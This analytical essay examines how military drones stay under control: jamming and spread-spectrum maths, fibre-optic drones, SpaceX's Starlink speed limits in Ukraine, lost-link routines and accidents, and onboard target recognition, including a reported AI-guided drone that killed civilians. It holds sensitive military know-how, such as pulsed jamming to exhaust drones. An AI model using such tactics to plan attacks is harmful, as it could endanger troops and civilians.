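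The table uses the same transmitters, 12 km apart, with the aircraft flying from the operator towards the jammer.

| Processing gain | Jammer-to-signal ratio 2 km from the jammer | Distance from the jammer at which the signals are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 9.1 km |
| 10 | 25 | 6 km |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 km |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.1 km |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.4 km |

Spreading lets the aircraft get closer to a jammer before it loses contact, but a drone attacking a vehicle with a jammer on its roof will still lose contact at some point. A drone with a gain of 1,000 flying at 30 metres per second would spend the last 1.1 km, about 37 seconds, with the jammer's signal stronger than the operator's.

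### Bookstaber's case for the transmitter

Bookstaber, in *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a paper from the late 1990s, argued that "technology tends to favor the broadcaster rather than the jammer". He relied on a formula from information theory for the most data a channel can carry:

C = W log₂(1 + B / (J × W))

C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth in hertz, and B is the power of the wanted signal. Bookstaber calls J the jamming power, but the formula works only if J is the jamming power in each hertz of the band, which makes J × W the jammer's total power. If the sender doubles the bandwidth, the jammer has to double its total power to keep J the same.

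A jammer with fixed power has to spread it more thinly as the band widens. If its total power is 250 times that of the wanted signal, the formula gives a capacity of about 0.0058 bits per second per hertz. A 10 MHz band could then carry about 58,000 bits per second, which is plenty for steering commands. Compressed video at 5 million bits per second would need about 870 MHz. However, jamming of the video link is usually weaker relative to the signal. In the earlier example, the jammer was only about 7 times stronger than the signal at the operator's receiver, and at that ratio 26 MHz would be enough. These are theoretical limits, and real radios carry less.

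This holds only while the jammer's crew don't know which part of the band the signal is using. If they can find and follow each hop fast enough, they can concentrate all their power on the right channel, and the extra width is useless. Bookstaber's answer was the microburst, a transmission so short that it ends before the jammer can find it. A burst suits a command or a set of coordinates, but live video needs continuous transmission, which gives the enemy much longer to find the signal.

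Bookstaber also expected that missiles that home in on radio transmissions would deter the use of powerful jammers. He expected a relay aircraft flying at an altitude of 15 km to have a direct line of sight to other aircraft more than 400 km away. He was writing about jets that would cost up to $15 million each and be supported by military satellites. An expensive radio adds little to that price, but it can cost more than the rest of a small attack drone.

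### Radio links in Ukraine

The radio war in Ukraine partly supports his view. The electronic warfare officer Secret, who has to keep up as drone video moves to higher frequencies, told The Kyiv Independent that some of the radio equipment his unit needs was once used mostly in laboratories and satellite ground stations. He said that one manufacturer, which had sold about a thousand units worldwide, received a request from Ukraine for five thousand. By changing frequency, drone operators force a large expense on the jammers, as Bookstaber and Ellis would both have hoped. The change also has a drawback for the operators, because hills and trees block higher frequencies more readily.

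Jammers, however, don't always need to overpower a link continuously. If a drone turns back whenever it loses contact, Secret's unit can switch the interference on and off to keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the newspaper that every advantage in this contest is temporary. The evidence from Ukraine fits that view better than the idea that the transmitter has a lasting advantage.

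Radio is still the usual choice for many short flights. An officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade, call sign Rishala, said in 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокне* that Russian forces in his sector used radio-controlled attack drones more often than cable-guided ones. He said the radio-controlled drones could normally fly up to 30 km, depending on weather and jamming. A larger winged drone can extend this range to 50 or 60 km by carrying one closer to its target, though he called such flights isolated cases. Gosselin-Malo (2025) also reported, in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, an interview with a Ukrainian drone trainer, that the use of these carrier aircraft and the contest over frequencies were both growing.

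### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam. As it flies, it unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line from a reel it carries. Russia first used these drones in large numbers in August 2024, against the Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia there and withdrew in March 2025. The cable alone can't explain the difference in losses. The Ukrainians depended on one supply road, so the drones' operators knew where to wait.

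Ukraine copied the idea within months. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that by September 2026 cable-guided drones made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. That share probably doesn't hold for the whole army. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report from late November, describes Ukraine's short-range drones as mostly radio-controlled, with some on cables. Still, cables are a nuisance, and a force would be unlikely to use them on most of its drones if its radio links were reliable.

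Rishala listed the drawbacks of controlling a drone by cable. The drone flies more slowly, has a shorter range and climbs less easily. The motors must also lift the reel, and the cable can snag or break behind the drone. But the link works behind hills and in other places with poor radio reception, and the drone is better suited to ambushes.

The reported range of cable drones has grown, although the claims vary in quality. The Atlantic Council gives more than 30 km for the type in general and about 40 km for one Ukrainian model. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia began using cable drones with a range of up to 50 km in late 2025, according to Forsal's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that 100 km reels were on sale in Russia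 in November. Their sale doesn't show that a drone can lift such a reel along with a warhead, or that a fibre of that length survives the flight.

Both armies' defences have changed much as Ellis would have predicted. Jamming doesn't affect a cable, so they spend their money on shooting the drones down. Ukraine has given more than ten units a gun turret that detects and tracks incoming drones and fires when an operator presses a button. Mobile teams with guns also hunt cable drones, which are easier to hit because they fly low and slowly. Rishala says the teams destroy many of these drones before they reach a target. Flying low also helps the attacker. In November 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, warned in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) that the Molniya drones were hard to detect.

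### Satellite terminals on drones

For longer flights, Ukraine relies on SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, and its military-grade version, Starshield. The terminal on the drone's back faces the sky, so it receives satellite signals well but picks up little from jammers on the ground. *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) explains that drones with these terminals resist most jamming.

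The same arrangement fails when the drone stops facing the sky. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the problem in a Business Insider interview relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. He said the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, sometimes loses its satellite connection in steep dives and hard turns. Target lock then completes the attack, so an operator can lose the chance to call it off even without jamming.

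### SpaceX as the owner of the link

SpaceX's decisions about access to Starlink have interrupted more drone operations at once than any jammer described above. Russia was the first to be affected in 2026. Its troops had obtained Starlink terminals through third countries, and at the end of 2025 they were fitting them to drones that could strike up to 80 km behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In January they began using these drones at scale. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) links their use to heavier attacks on Ukrainian supply lines.

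Ukraine asked SpaceX for help. As a stopgap, the company first cut off any Starlink terminal in Ukraine moving faster than about 75 km/h, because the Russian drones flew faster than that, according to Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*. Later, only terminals on an approved list kept service. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective, but it did not define effectiveness. It expected Russia to need three to five years to develop an adequate replacement. That may be optimistic, since UNIAN has reported that Ukraine has about a year to prepare jamming against Rassvet, a Russian system that works on the same principle.

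SpaceX restricted Ukraine's own drones on the night of 14 October, when terminals with the Starshield service began to lose their connection above 160 km/h. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, quotes a soldier whose unit first blamed the weather and then warned others not to launch. Some units already had drones in the air. According to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed.

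Slower drones also lost their connections. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps told Reuters that connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h (*Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, The Straits Times, 2026). The drones kept flying, covering between 300 and 670 metres without an operator during each dropout.

The restriction lasted ten days. Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) reports that Musk said he had ordered it because Ukraine was breaking the terms of service by using Starlink for lethal strikes. In the same statement, he called Starlink the only system in Ukraine that "cannot be jammed or blown up". A Ukrainian defence ministry insider disputed his account of the rules, saying that any terminal had to join Starshield to work on the move.

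A second speed limit began in early November. Zoria (2026) reported it in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, nearly three weeks after full service had returned. SpaceX denied changing anything, according to UNN's *After the latest Starshield outages, the speed restriction remains in place* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limit applied along the whole front line and over occupied territory. But a senior Ukrainian officer told Myronyshena (2026) that it applied only over occupied land and called it a political decision (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). The limit was still in place at the end of November.

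A drone that has to fly slowly is easier to shoot down. One pilot told the Wall Street Journal that hitting a target often took more drones than before, because more of them fell to Russian fire or lost contact. Ellis recommended measuring the number of drones needed per hit, but the pilot gave no figure. Other operators could sometimes reach 200 km/h over occupied areas, while at other times the link failed even at low speed.

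The effect on air defence looks smaller. Ukraine's interceptor drones need a fast link to catch Russia's jet-powered drones, yet the share of jet-powered drones that Ukraine shot down fell only from 77 to about 74 per cent during the October restriction, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Fighter aircraft and other weapons can shoot down some of these drones at greater cost, and ten days is a short period, so the figure is weak evidence of what a limit lasting months would do.

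Replacing Starlink would be slow. Mobile-phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Drones can relay radio signals to one another, but the equipment is expensive and the video often lags. Europe's OneWeb has far fewer satellites. Some Ukrainian teams use HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that also works over Russia, where Starlink doesn't, but it needs specialists on hand during the mission. Many drones would also have to go back to the factory for new equipment. Ellis's comparison left out the risk that a supplier could cut the link without the enemy having to do anything, and processing gain does not protect against that risk.

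### Where links have held

| Link | Reported reach | How long it has worked | What interrupts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, small attack drones | Usually up to 30 km | Until the other side changes its equipment or software, sometimes overnight | Jamming, terrain |
| Fibre-optic cable | 30 to 40 km, with claims of 50 km | Since August 2024 | A broken strand, gunfire |
| Starlink on Russian drones | Up to 80 km behind the front | From late 2025 to 1 February 2026 | SpaceX's block |
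| Starshield on Ukrainian drones | Deep into occupied Ukraine | About eight months at full speed, to 14 October 2026; ten days of limits, then less than three weeks at full speed | SpaceX's speed limits, steep dives |

Nearly all of these figures come from Ukrainian soldiers and officials, or from journalists who interviewed them. The soldiers and officials know the equipment well, but their government wants Washington and SpaceX to lift the speed limit, which gives them a reason to stress the losses. Russian evidence has the opposite bias. The Atlantic Council tracked cable drones using strike videos from Russian war bloggers, who have little reason to publish flights on which the cable snapped. None of these accounts gives the share of all flights that lose contact before the operator has chosen a target, so it remains unknown how much failed links add to the cost of destroying each target.

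## Fixed programs: lost-contact routines and preplanned missions

When its control link fails, a remotely piloted aircraft follows instructions stored on board earlier, and nobody can correct them until contact returns. Cruise missiles and some reconnaissance aircraft are designed to follow stored instructions from launch. In both cases, the outcome depends on how well planners foresaw the conditions the aircraft would meet.

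### Cantwell's account of lost-link routines

Cantwell (2021) writes in *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* that crews should assume the link will fail, usually at the worst moment. Cantwell, a US Air Force brigadier general, commanded the NATO force at Sigonella, Italy, that flies the RQ-4D Phoenix, a surveillance aircraft derived from the Global Hawk.

An aircraft that loses contact may turn, descend or change speed. Usually it then flies to a holding area the crew chose earlier and waits there for the link to return. A holding area safe at take-off can become dangerous a few hours later if a storm moves in or the enemy brings up an anti-aircraft missile. Pilots therefore keep updating the routine while they have contact.

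Cantwell gives the example of a routine in which the aircraft holds for three hours and then flies home. If it has only two hours of fuel when contact ends, it circles until the engine stops and then crashes. A safer rule would work out the holding time from the fuel on board:

longest hold = flying time left − time to fly home − reserve

With two hours of fuel, a 50-minute flight home and a 20-minute reserve, the aircraft could hold for 50 minutes. But the RQ-4D that Cantwell describes depended on its pilot to keep track of fuel, borders, enemy threats and failing equipment. It needed little help with basic flying and could land by itself. Engineers could have automated more, but Cantwell estimated that each new sensor, connection or set of automatic inputs would cost millions of dollars, partly because it had to be certified as airworthy. He concluded that keeping a human in the loop is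 often cheaper.

Pilots also have to switch off some automatic actions that are normally safe. The RQ-4D breaks off a landing and climbs away if it detects a problem such as a bad approach angle. In icing conditions, the climb would take it back into the air where ice forms, so the pilot disables this function on the way down. If the link failed before the pilot did this, the aircraft would presumably still climb away.

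### Losing contact near a border

Even a well-written routine can start too late. The RQ-4D has several control links, and when one fails it tries the others. Meanwhile it flies on at 350 knots (180 metres per second), following the pilot's last instruction. Cantwell worried about this most on flights near a border, because the aircraft needs so much room to turn:

turning radius = speed² / (g × tangent of the bank angle)

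Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The RQ-4D banks at less than 20 degrees, which gives a turn radius of at least 9.1 km, in line with Cantwell's figure of more than 5 miles. If it is heading straight for a border 20 km away, it must start to turn within 10.9 km, or about 60 seconds, to avoid crossing it. If it spends 30 seconds trying each of two backup links before it starts the routine, it uses up all of that time.

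Cantwell's remedy is to switch off the backup links by hand. The aircraft then obeys the pilot on the main link or, if that link fails, immediately starts its lost-contact routine, which in this case means turning away from the border. The crew accept a greater chance of losing contact to be surer of what the aircraft will do if that happens.

### Five responses to lost contact

The table shows five simple responses for an armed, reusable aircraft that loses contact on its way to a target its operator has already approved.

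| Response | Jamming lasts two minutes | Satellite navigation fails too | Friendly troops move into the target area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Delays the attack, or ends it if the aircraft doesn't turn round again | May miss the base or stray over a border | No attack |
| Hold | Loses little time, then resumes under control | Drifts away from the holding area | No attack while it holds |
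| Continue | Attacks on time | May hit the wrong place | Attacks the troops |
| Land at once | Gives up the mission, and possibly the aircraft, for a brief interruption | May come down on people, obstacles or enemy ground | No attack, but it may land near the troops |
| Self-destruct | Destroys a working aircraft for nothing | Stops it straying, but wreckage falls in an unplanned place | No attack, but wreckage may hit the troops |

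Holding is the best response to brief jamming. If satellite navigation also fails, inertial drift makes a long hold or a long flight home riskier. Bookstaber expected an unmanned combat aircraft that lost contact to loiter or turn for home. He also wanted it to carry a reliable self-destruct mechanism, to protect people on the ground if it went out of control and to keep its technology and data from the enemy.

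Designers can combine these responses. For example, an aircraft might hold until it has just enough fuel to get home, then return, destroying itself only if it leaves a permitted area. Each step depends on something the aircraft can measure, such as time, fuel or position. The aircraft can't tell that friendly troops have arrived unless somebody sends it their location, and the link that would carry that message has failed. Cantwell expected the problem to grow when unmanned aircraft take on missions with lethal force, because they will need more information from outside, including where friendly and enemy forces are.

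For an aircraft that can't detect such a change, the safe course is to treat lost contact as a withdrawal of permission to attack. But the enemy can then stop attacks by jamming. An army that sends cheap one-way drones may prefer them to continue after losing contact, since a drone that turns back may be lost anyway, but then nobody can call off the attack.

### Switching a jammer on and off

Secret told The Kyiv Independent that his unit exploits the return response of Russian drones by jamming them on and off. Each time a drone heads for its target again, his crew resume jamming and it turns back, until it runs out of fuel.

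The drone's software works correctly throughout. It responds to the tenth interruption exactly as it did to the first, because the rule depends only on whether the drone has a signal now. The crew don't have to wait for the tank to empty. If a drone is 10 minutes from its target with fuel for 40 minutes, a delay of just over 30 minutes puts the target out of reach. If each cycle of turning back and forth takes four minutes, eight cycles are enough.

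Russian engineers could change the rule so that the drone continues after a third interruption, or tries again from another direction. A crew who saw a few flights could probably work out the new rule too, but the trick fails against drones that continue after the first interruption. Secret's account shows how an enemy can benefit from a response meant to save the aircraft, though he did not say how many drones his unit has exhausted this way.

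### Aircraft that failed to follow their routines

On 13 September 2009, a US fighter shot down an American Reaper over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, controllers lost control of the aircraft during a combat mission, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. It hit a mountainside in a remote part of the north, with no reports of civilian injuries. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* reports that an F-15E pilot used a Sidewinder missile, and that this was the first time a pilot had to shoot down a stray unmanned aircraft. Air Force spokesman Frank Hartnett told the magazine that the order came only after controllers had tried every way of regaining control.

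Leaked Pentagon documents later indicated that the Reaper was armed and heading towards Tajikistan, according to a New York Times report cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. The Air Force's announcement did not explain why the aircraft had neither entered a holding pattern nor turned back. The cause could have been an error in its lost-contact routine or a fault that damaged more than the control link.

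Coalition aircraft destroyed another Reaper in northern Syria in 2016. *Air Force MQ-9 Reaper Drone Crashed in Syria* (2016) reports that operators had lost control of it and that enemy fire was not the cause. It calls the event a crash, so it is unclear whether the coalition aircraft shot the Reaper down or bombed its wreckage.

On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, some 75 minutes into a test flight. Its lost-contact routine should have brought it back to base, but it flew 32 km the wrong way and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman, who told the New York Times that the return program "did not happen as planned".

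CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the Fire Scout was still about 40 miles (64 km) from the capital, and that controllers regained control after about 20 minutes by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that had allowed the helicopter to depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted the helicopter's flights and wrote a correction. The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010), citing press reports, adds that an operator's action had combined with the error.

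By then, the Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours without a similar incident. That record is weak evidence that the lost-link routine is reliable, because flying with a working link doesn't test it. Testers have to cut the link on purpose at many points in the flight.

Damage can prevent an aircraft from carrying out even a sound lost-contact routine. On 22 June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire aboard a Predator and damaged its electrical system, data link and flight controls, and the engine then failed. A U.S. Air Force investigation found that the damage had prevented the aircraft from flying its lost-link routine.

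Planners will underestimate the risk of losing an aircraft if they treat link loss and failure of the lost-contact routine as unrelated. If one flight in 100 loses its link and the routine fails one time in 100, they would expect to lose one aircraft in 10,000 flights. The rate is higher if a single event, such as a fire, can cause both failures.

The lack of contact also makes it hard to find out why an aircraft was lost. On 13 May 2009, a Predator lost the link carrying its data to the ground station and never returned to base. Nobody found a crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another Predator disappeared on 4 September 2017 at 13,000 feet. Radar controllers and a fighter in the area could not detect it with certainty where contact had ended or near its emergency route. The U.S. Air Force board attributed the loss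 to the broken link and the failure to restore it, but without wreckage the board could not establish whether the Predator had followed its lost-contact routine.

### Cruise missiles and reusable aircraft

A cruise missile is the simplest case of a mission fixed before launch. Clark compared it with the reusable unmanned combat aircraft that the US Air Force hoped to build. He expected the aircraft to accept mission changes, abort without destroying itself and strike mobile targets. The first two columns below follow his comparison, and the last shows how much of the aircraft's advantage depends on the control link.

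| Event | Cruise missile with a stored target | Reusable aircraft with a working link | Reusable aircraft without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders change the mission | Flies the old mission | Receives new instructions | Flies the old mission or its lost-link routine |
| Commanders abort the attack | Cannot return for reuse | Brings its weapons home | Comes home only if its routine provides for it |
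| The target moves | Attacks the old position | An operator can redirect it | Has no new position to fly to |

Launch distance also matters. Lieutenant Colonel Mike Leahy, who helped run DARPA's project for such an aircraft, told Clark that cruise missiles start from far away, while a stealthy aircraft could wait much closer to the target. This would shorten the time between the decision to attack and the strike. A missile that flies 1,000 km at 800 km/h takes 75 minutes to arrive, during which a mobile rocket launcher driving at 40 km/h can move 50 km. An aircraft that waits 40 km away and flies in at the same speed as the missile takes three minutes, during which the launcher can move 2 km. Operators could use a data link to give a missile a new target in flight, but the enemy could jam the link.

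Cost also matters in the comparison, because each attack uses up a missile. Bookstaber compared two cruise missiles at $750,000 each with a $15 million aircraft that could deliver the same weight of weapons and return, at an extra cost of $100,000 per flight. He calculated that the aircraft would be cheaper if no more than 5 per cent of flights ended in its loss, but his figures give a limit of about 9 per cent, since each flight saves $1.4 million and about 11 flights would pay for a new aircraft. Aircraft lost because a link or a routine failed count towards that limit, as do those the enemy shoots down.

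Clark also listed advantages of the cruise missile. American forces knew the technology, had used it successfully in combat and had learned to combine it with crewed aircraft. It needed almost no radio capacity and very little command and control. Reusable unmanned aircraft would have to match that record with a new, more complicated system, and nobody had shown by 2000 that they could.

### Two Global Hawk accidents in 1999

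The Global Hawk, which largely flew itself along a stored route, had two accidents within nine months. The first happened when an aircraft received a valid command that was not meant for it, and the second happened because the mission plan contained an incorrect command.

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk received a flight-termination signal while flying over the California desert. Test aircraft carry a receiver for this signal so that controllers can crash a runaway aircraft before it reaches a populated area. The Global Hawk shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for a fatal spiral. The pilot of the F-16 flying alongside saw it roll onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dive into the ground, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*.

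The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a team was testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month. Air Force investigators found that the Nellis and Edwards test ranges each managed their own radio frequencies and did not have to coordinate, FlightGlobal reported. Bob Ettinger, the manufacturer's programme manager, told Norris that the aircraft was high enough to pick up the transmission from more than 250 km away. Over flat ground, an aircraft needs to be only about 5 km up to have line of sight to a transmitter at that distance.

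The $45 million aircraft had responded as its designers intended. Nobody had a chance to disregard the command, although anyone watching the flight would have known there was no emergency. The Air Force changed the termination procedures afterwards.

On 6 December 1999, another Global Hawk landed at Edwards and came to a full stop. It then accelerated and ran off the runway, collapsing its nose gear and damaging its sensors. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the aircraft had received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots (287 km/h). Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, attributes the accident to a software glitch, but "planning error" describes it better because the aircraft carried out the commands in its mission plan.

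The crew had recalled the aircraft early because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay. Heavy traffic at the base then forced it to use a secondary landing and taxi plan, and nobody had checked that plan's taxi commands. The aircraft began to accelerate and turn as it would after take-off. Planning a flight took weeks or months, and the team was preparing five or more missions at once, so an error in a plan they hardly expected to use was easy to miss.

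Omitting an option from a mission plan can do as much damage as including a wrong one. In June 2018, a Global Hawk on its way to the Middle East lost its engine to an oil leak, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The pilot, still in control, glided for almost an hour towards Rota in Spain, then ditched the aircraft in the sea. Planners had left three closer airfields in Portugal out of the mission plan for administrative reasons. The Global Hawk could land automatically only where the plan contained suitable waypoints, and the Air Force did not teach its pilots to land it by hand. The loss cost $98.83 million. Investigators also blamed overconfidence after 295,000 flight hours of nearly flawless performance.

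### The case for fixed programs

The clearest advantage of a fixed program is that the aircraft needs no control link. An enemy can't stop the attack by jamming the link or locate the operator by tracing control signals, and a satellite company can't interrupt the mission by cutting off communications service. The aircraft may still need satellite navigation.

A fixed program also makes the aircraft predictable to its own side. Clark noted that planners already knew how to keep other aircraft clear of cruise missiles, but that an unmanned aircraft that changed its route in flight would be harder to plan around. Cantwell wanted aircraft that lose contact to behave safely, effectively and, "most of all", predictably. A crew that knows the routine can warn air traffic controllers and look for the aircraft in the right place.

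The enemy can exploit the same predictability, as Secret's unit did. Planners could reduce this danger by changing the routine between flights but keeping it fixed during each one, so that their own side would know the current version and the enemy would have less opportunity to learn it. This would require more planning and testing, and the Global Hawk team already had too much planning to do.

Testers can compare a fixed program with a written plan, because both consist of a limited number of steps. If a plan has 200 waypoints and provides for three emergencies at each, it has 600 branches, and a simulator that takes five minutes per branch could run them all in 50 hours. Such a test would have had a good chance of finding the 155-knot taxi command. Testing every ordered pair of emergencies would require 360,000 runs and take the same simulator more than three years. The taxi accident followed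 such a combination, an early return and a crowded airfield.

These tests establish only that the aircraft follows the plan. The Global Hawk lost in 2018 could have passed them all, because its plan omitted the Portuguese airfields and testers would have had no landings there to check. The tests also would not have revealed that a base in another state was about to transmit the termination signal.

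Fixed programs therefore work best when the target cannot move and the conditions around it are unlikely to change before the weapon arrives. A bridge stays in place, although planners cannot know who will be crossing it. A mobile rocket launcher may have moved to different surroundings by then, so an aircraft sent to attack it without a communications link would have to find it again by itself.

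## Onboard target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

A drone that loses its link can still finish an attack if onboard software takes over part of the operator's work. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, said such software can navigate, choose a target, or fly towards one. Journalists writing about "AI drones" often don't say which of these they mean, although choosing a target is much harder than the other two.

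| | What people supply | What the software compares | Typical cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual navigation | A route and pictures of the ground along it | The camera image with the stored pictures | Snow, fog or darkness changes how the ground looks |
| Target lock | A mark on one object in the video | Each video frame with earlier ones | Smoke or trees hide the object, or a similar one passes close by |
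| Independent search | An area and a list of target types | Everything in view with patterns learned from examples | A target looks unlike the examples, or something harmless looks like them |

### Navigating by pictures of the ground

In visual navigation, the software rotates and scales a camera image of the ground, then shifts it across a stored picture until the roads, rivers and field edges line up. The best fit gives the drone's position. Between these position fixes, the drone relies on inertial navigation. If this drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown and the drone gets a fix every 5 km, the error grows to about 100 metres before each correction. Without fixes, it would reach 4 km on a 200 km flight.

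According to UNIAN, Ukrainian combat analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko said that some systems already fly a route without a person controlling them by matching camera images to stored satellite maps. *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, published by International Business Times Australia, reports that Ukrainian intelligence found similar navigation on the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The Susanin system on Russia's Geran-4 works on the same principle.

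Two wheat fields can look alike from above, and fresh snow can hide the edges of both. But the software has a rough estimate of the drone's position, so it can reject a match that would put the drone 10 km from where it was a minute earlier. An enemy also can't easily alter landmarks such as rivers and motorways. If the method still fails, the drone goes off course, which is dangerous if it carries a live warhead and attacks a stored position.

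### Following a marked object

Once an operator has marked an object, target lock searches each new video frame for the same pattern near the object's predicted position. It then corrects the drone's course to keep the object in the right place in the picture. The object appears larger and its appearance changes as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the pattern.

NPR reports that The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone hands control to an onboard computer for the last 500 metres. At 30 metres per second, that takes about 17 seconds, or roughly 420 frames at 25 frames per second. If the software had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the right object from one frame to the next and could never recover from a mistake, it would still be tracking the right object at the end of about 66 per cent of attacks. At 99.99 per cent, the figure would be about 96 per cent. In practice, errors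 tend to cluster, for instance when smoke covers the vehicle for a second, and good software can often find the object again.

Target lock can follow an object without identifying it. A truck of a type the designers never saw is as easy to follow as a familiar one if it stands out from the road. If the operator marked an ambulance by mistake, the drone would follow it just as reliably. Some versions also use learned recognition to find an object again after it disappears from view, so they face some of the same difficulties as a drone that searches for targets independently.

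Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, provides the best-known figures for the benefit. She estimated that autonomous navigation, a category that included target lock, raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. On average, an attacker would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. If a drone costs $500 and 15 per cent of them hit, each hit costs about $3,300. If target lock raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, a drone equipped with it costs less per hit at any price below $2,500.

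These estimates come from drones in use, not from a trial in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of target with and without the software. Crews with the newest equipment may be better trained, and commanders may give them easier targets. A large improvement is still plausible because small drones often lose their signal during the final dive, when target lock takes over.

### Operation Spiderweb

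Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is the best-known example of onboard guidance in the war. Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airfields in trucks and said they hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters they estimated up to 20. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets.

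This description combines programmed flight with target recognition. Operators had also picked target groups on their screens, so the description is not evidence that the drones searched for bombers by themselves. Ukraine's total includes both hits under remote control and hits after a lost signal, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate for the software.

An airfield was also an unusually easy place to recognize targets. Large bombers stood in the open, on concrete, at locations that planners could study in advance. A system that works there may do much worse at dusk on a road where soldiers have covered their vehicles with branches.

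### Searching without an operator

Before a drone can search an area by itself, engineers train its software on thousands of labelled images of categories such as "military truck" or "person". In flight, the software picks out objects in the camera image and scores how well each matches a category. If the score passes a set threshold, the drone can attack.

Military analyst Oleksii Hetman said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that target recognition software does not understand the situation the way an operator does. Another expert told UNN that a drone sent 200 km on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to keep guiding drones to the right area before the drones begin searching for targets.

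Sources disagree about how widely armies use independent search. Zhluktenko said all systems now on the battlefield still have a human in the loop to a very great extent. However, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use the Bumblebee, a drone whose software can pick a target from a stored set, lock on and attack with or without a pilot. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026) said the software could spot a target a kilometre away, before the operator saw it, and draw a square around it.

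These accounts are compatible if the drones can work without a pilot but soldiers mostly use the software to point out targets and still approve the attack themselves. Zhluktenko is also better placed to know what Ukrainian units do than what Russian engineers are testing, and the strongest evidence of independent search comes from a Russian drone.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, cites Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage. They said that operators had directed the drone to the petrol station and that its onboard software then chose the exact target.

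*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the recovered drones had no antennas for remote control. This alone proved little, because a drone on a programmed route doesn't need them either. Ukrainian specialists also read an unencrypted computer module, which held code and pictures of the terrain. They concluded that the software had been trained to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. American journalists saw two other drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and each contained a small Nvidia computer that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars.

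This is much stronger evidence than a video of a drone behaving oddly, because it includes the drone's instructions. However, all the specialists who examined the module were Ukrainian. Bondar, the CSIS analyst, said that if the findings are confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

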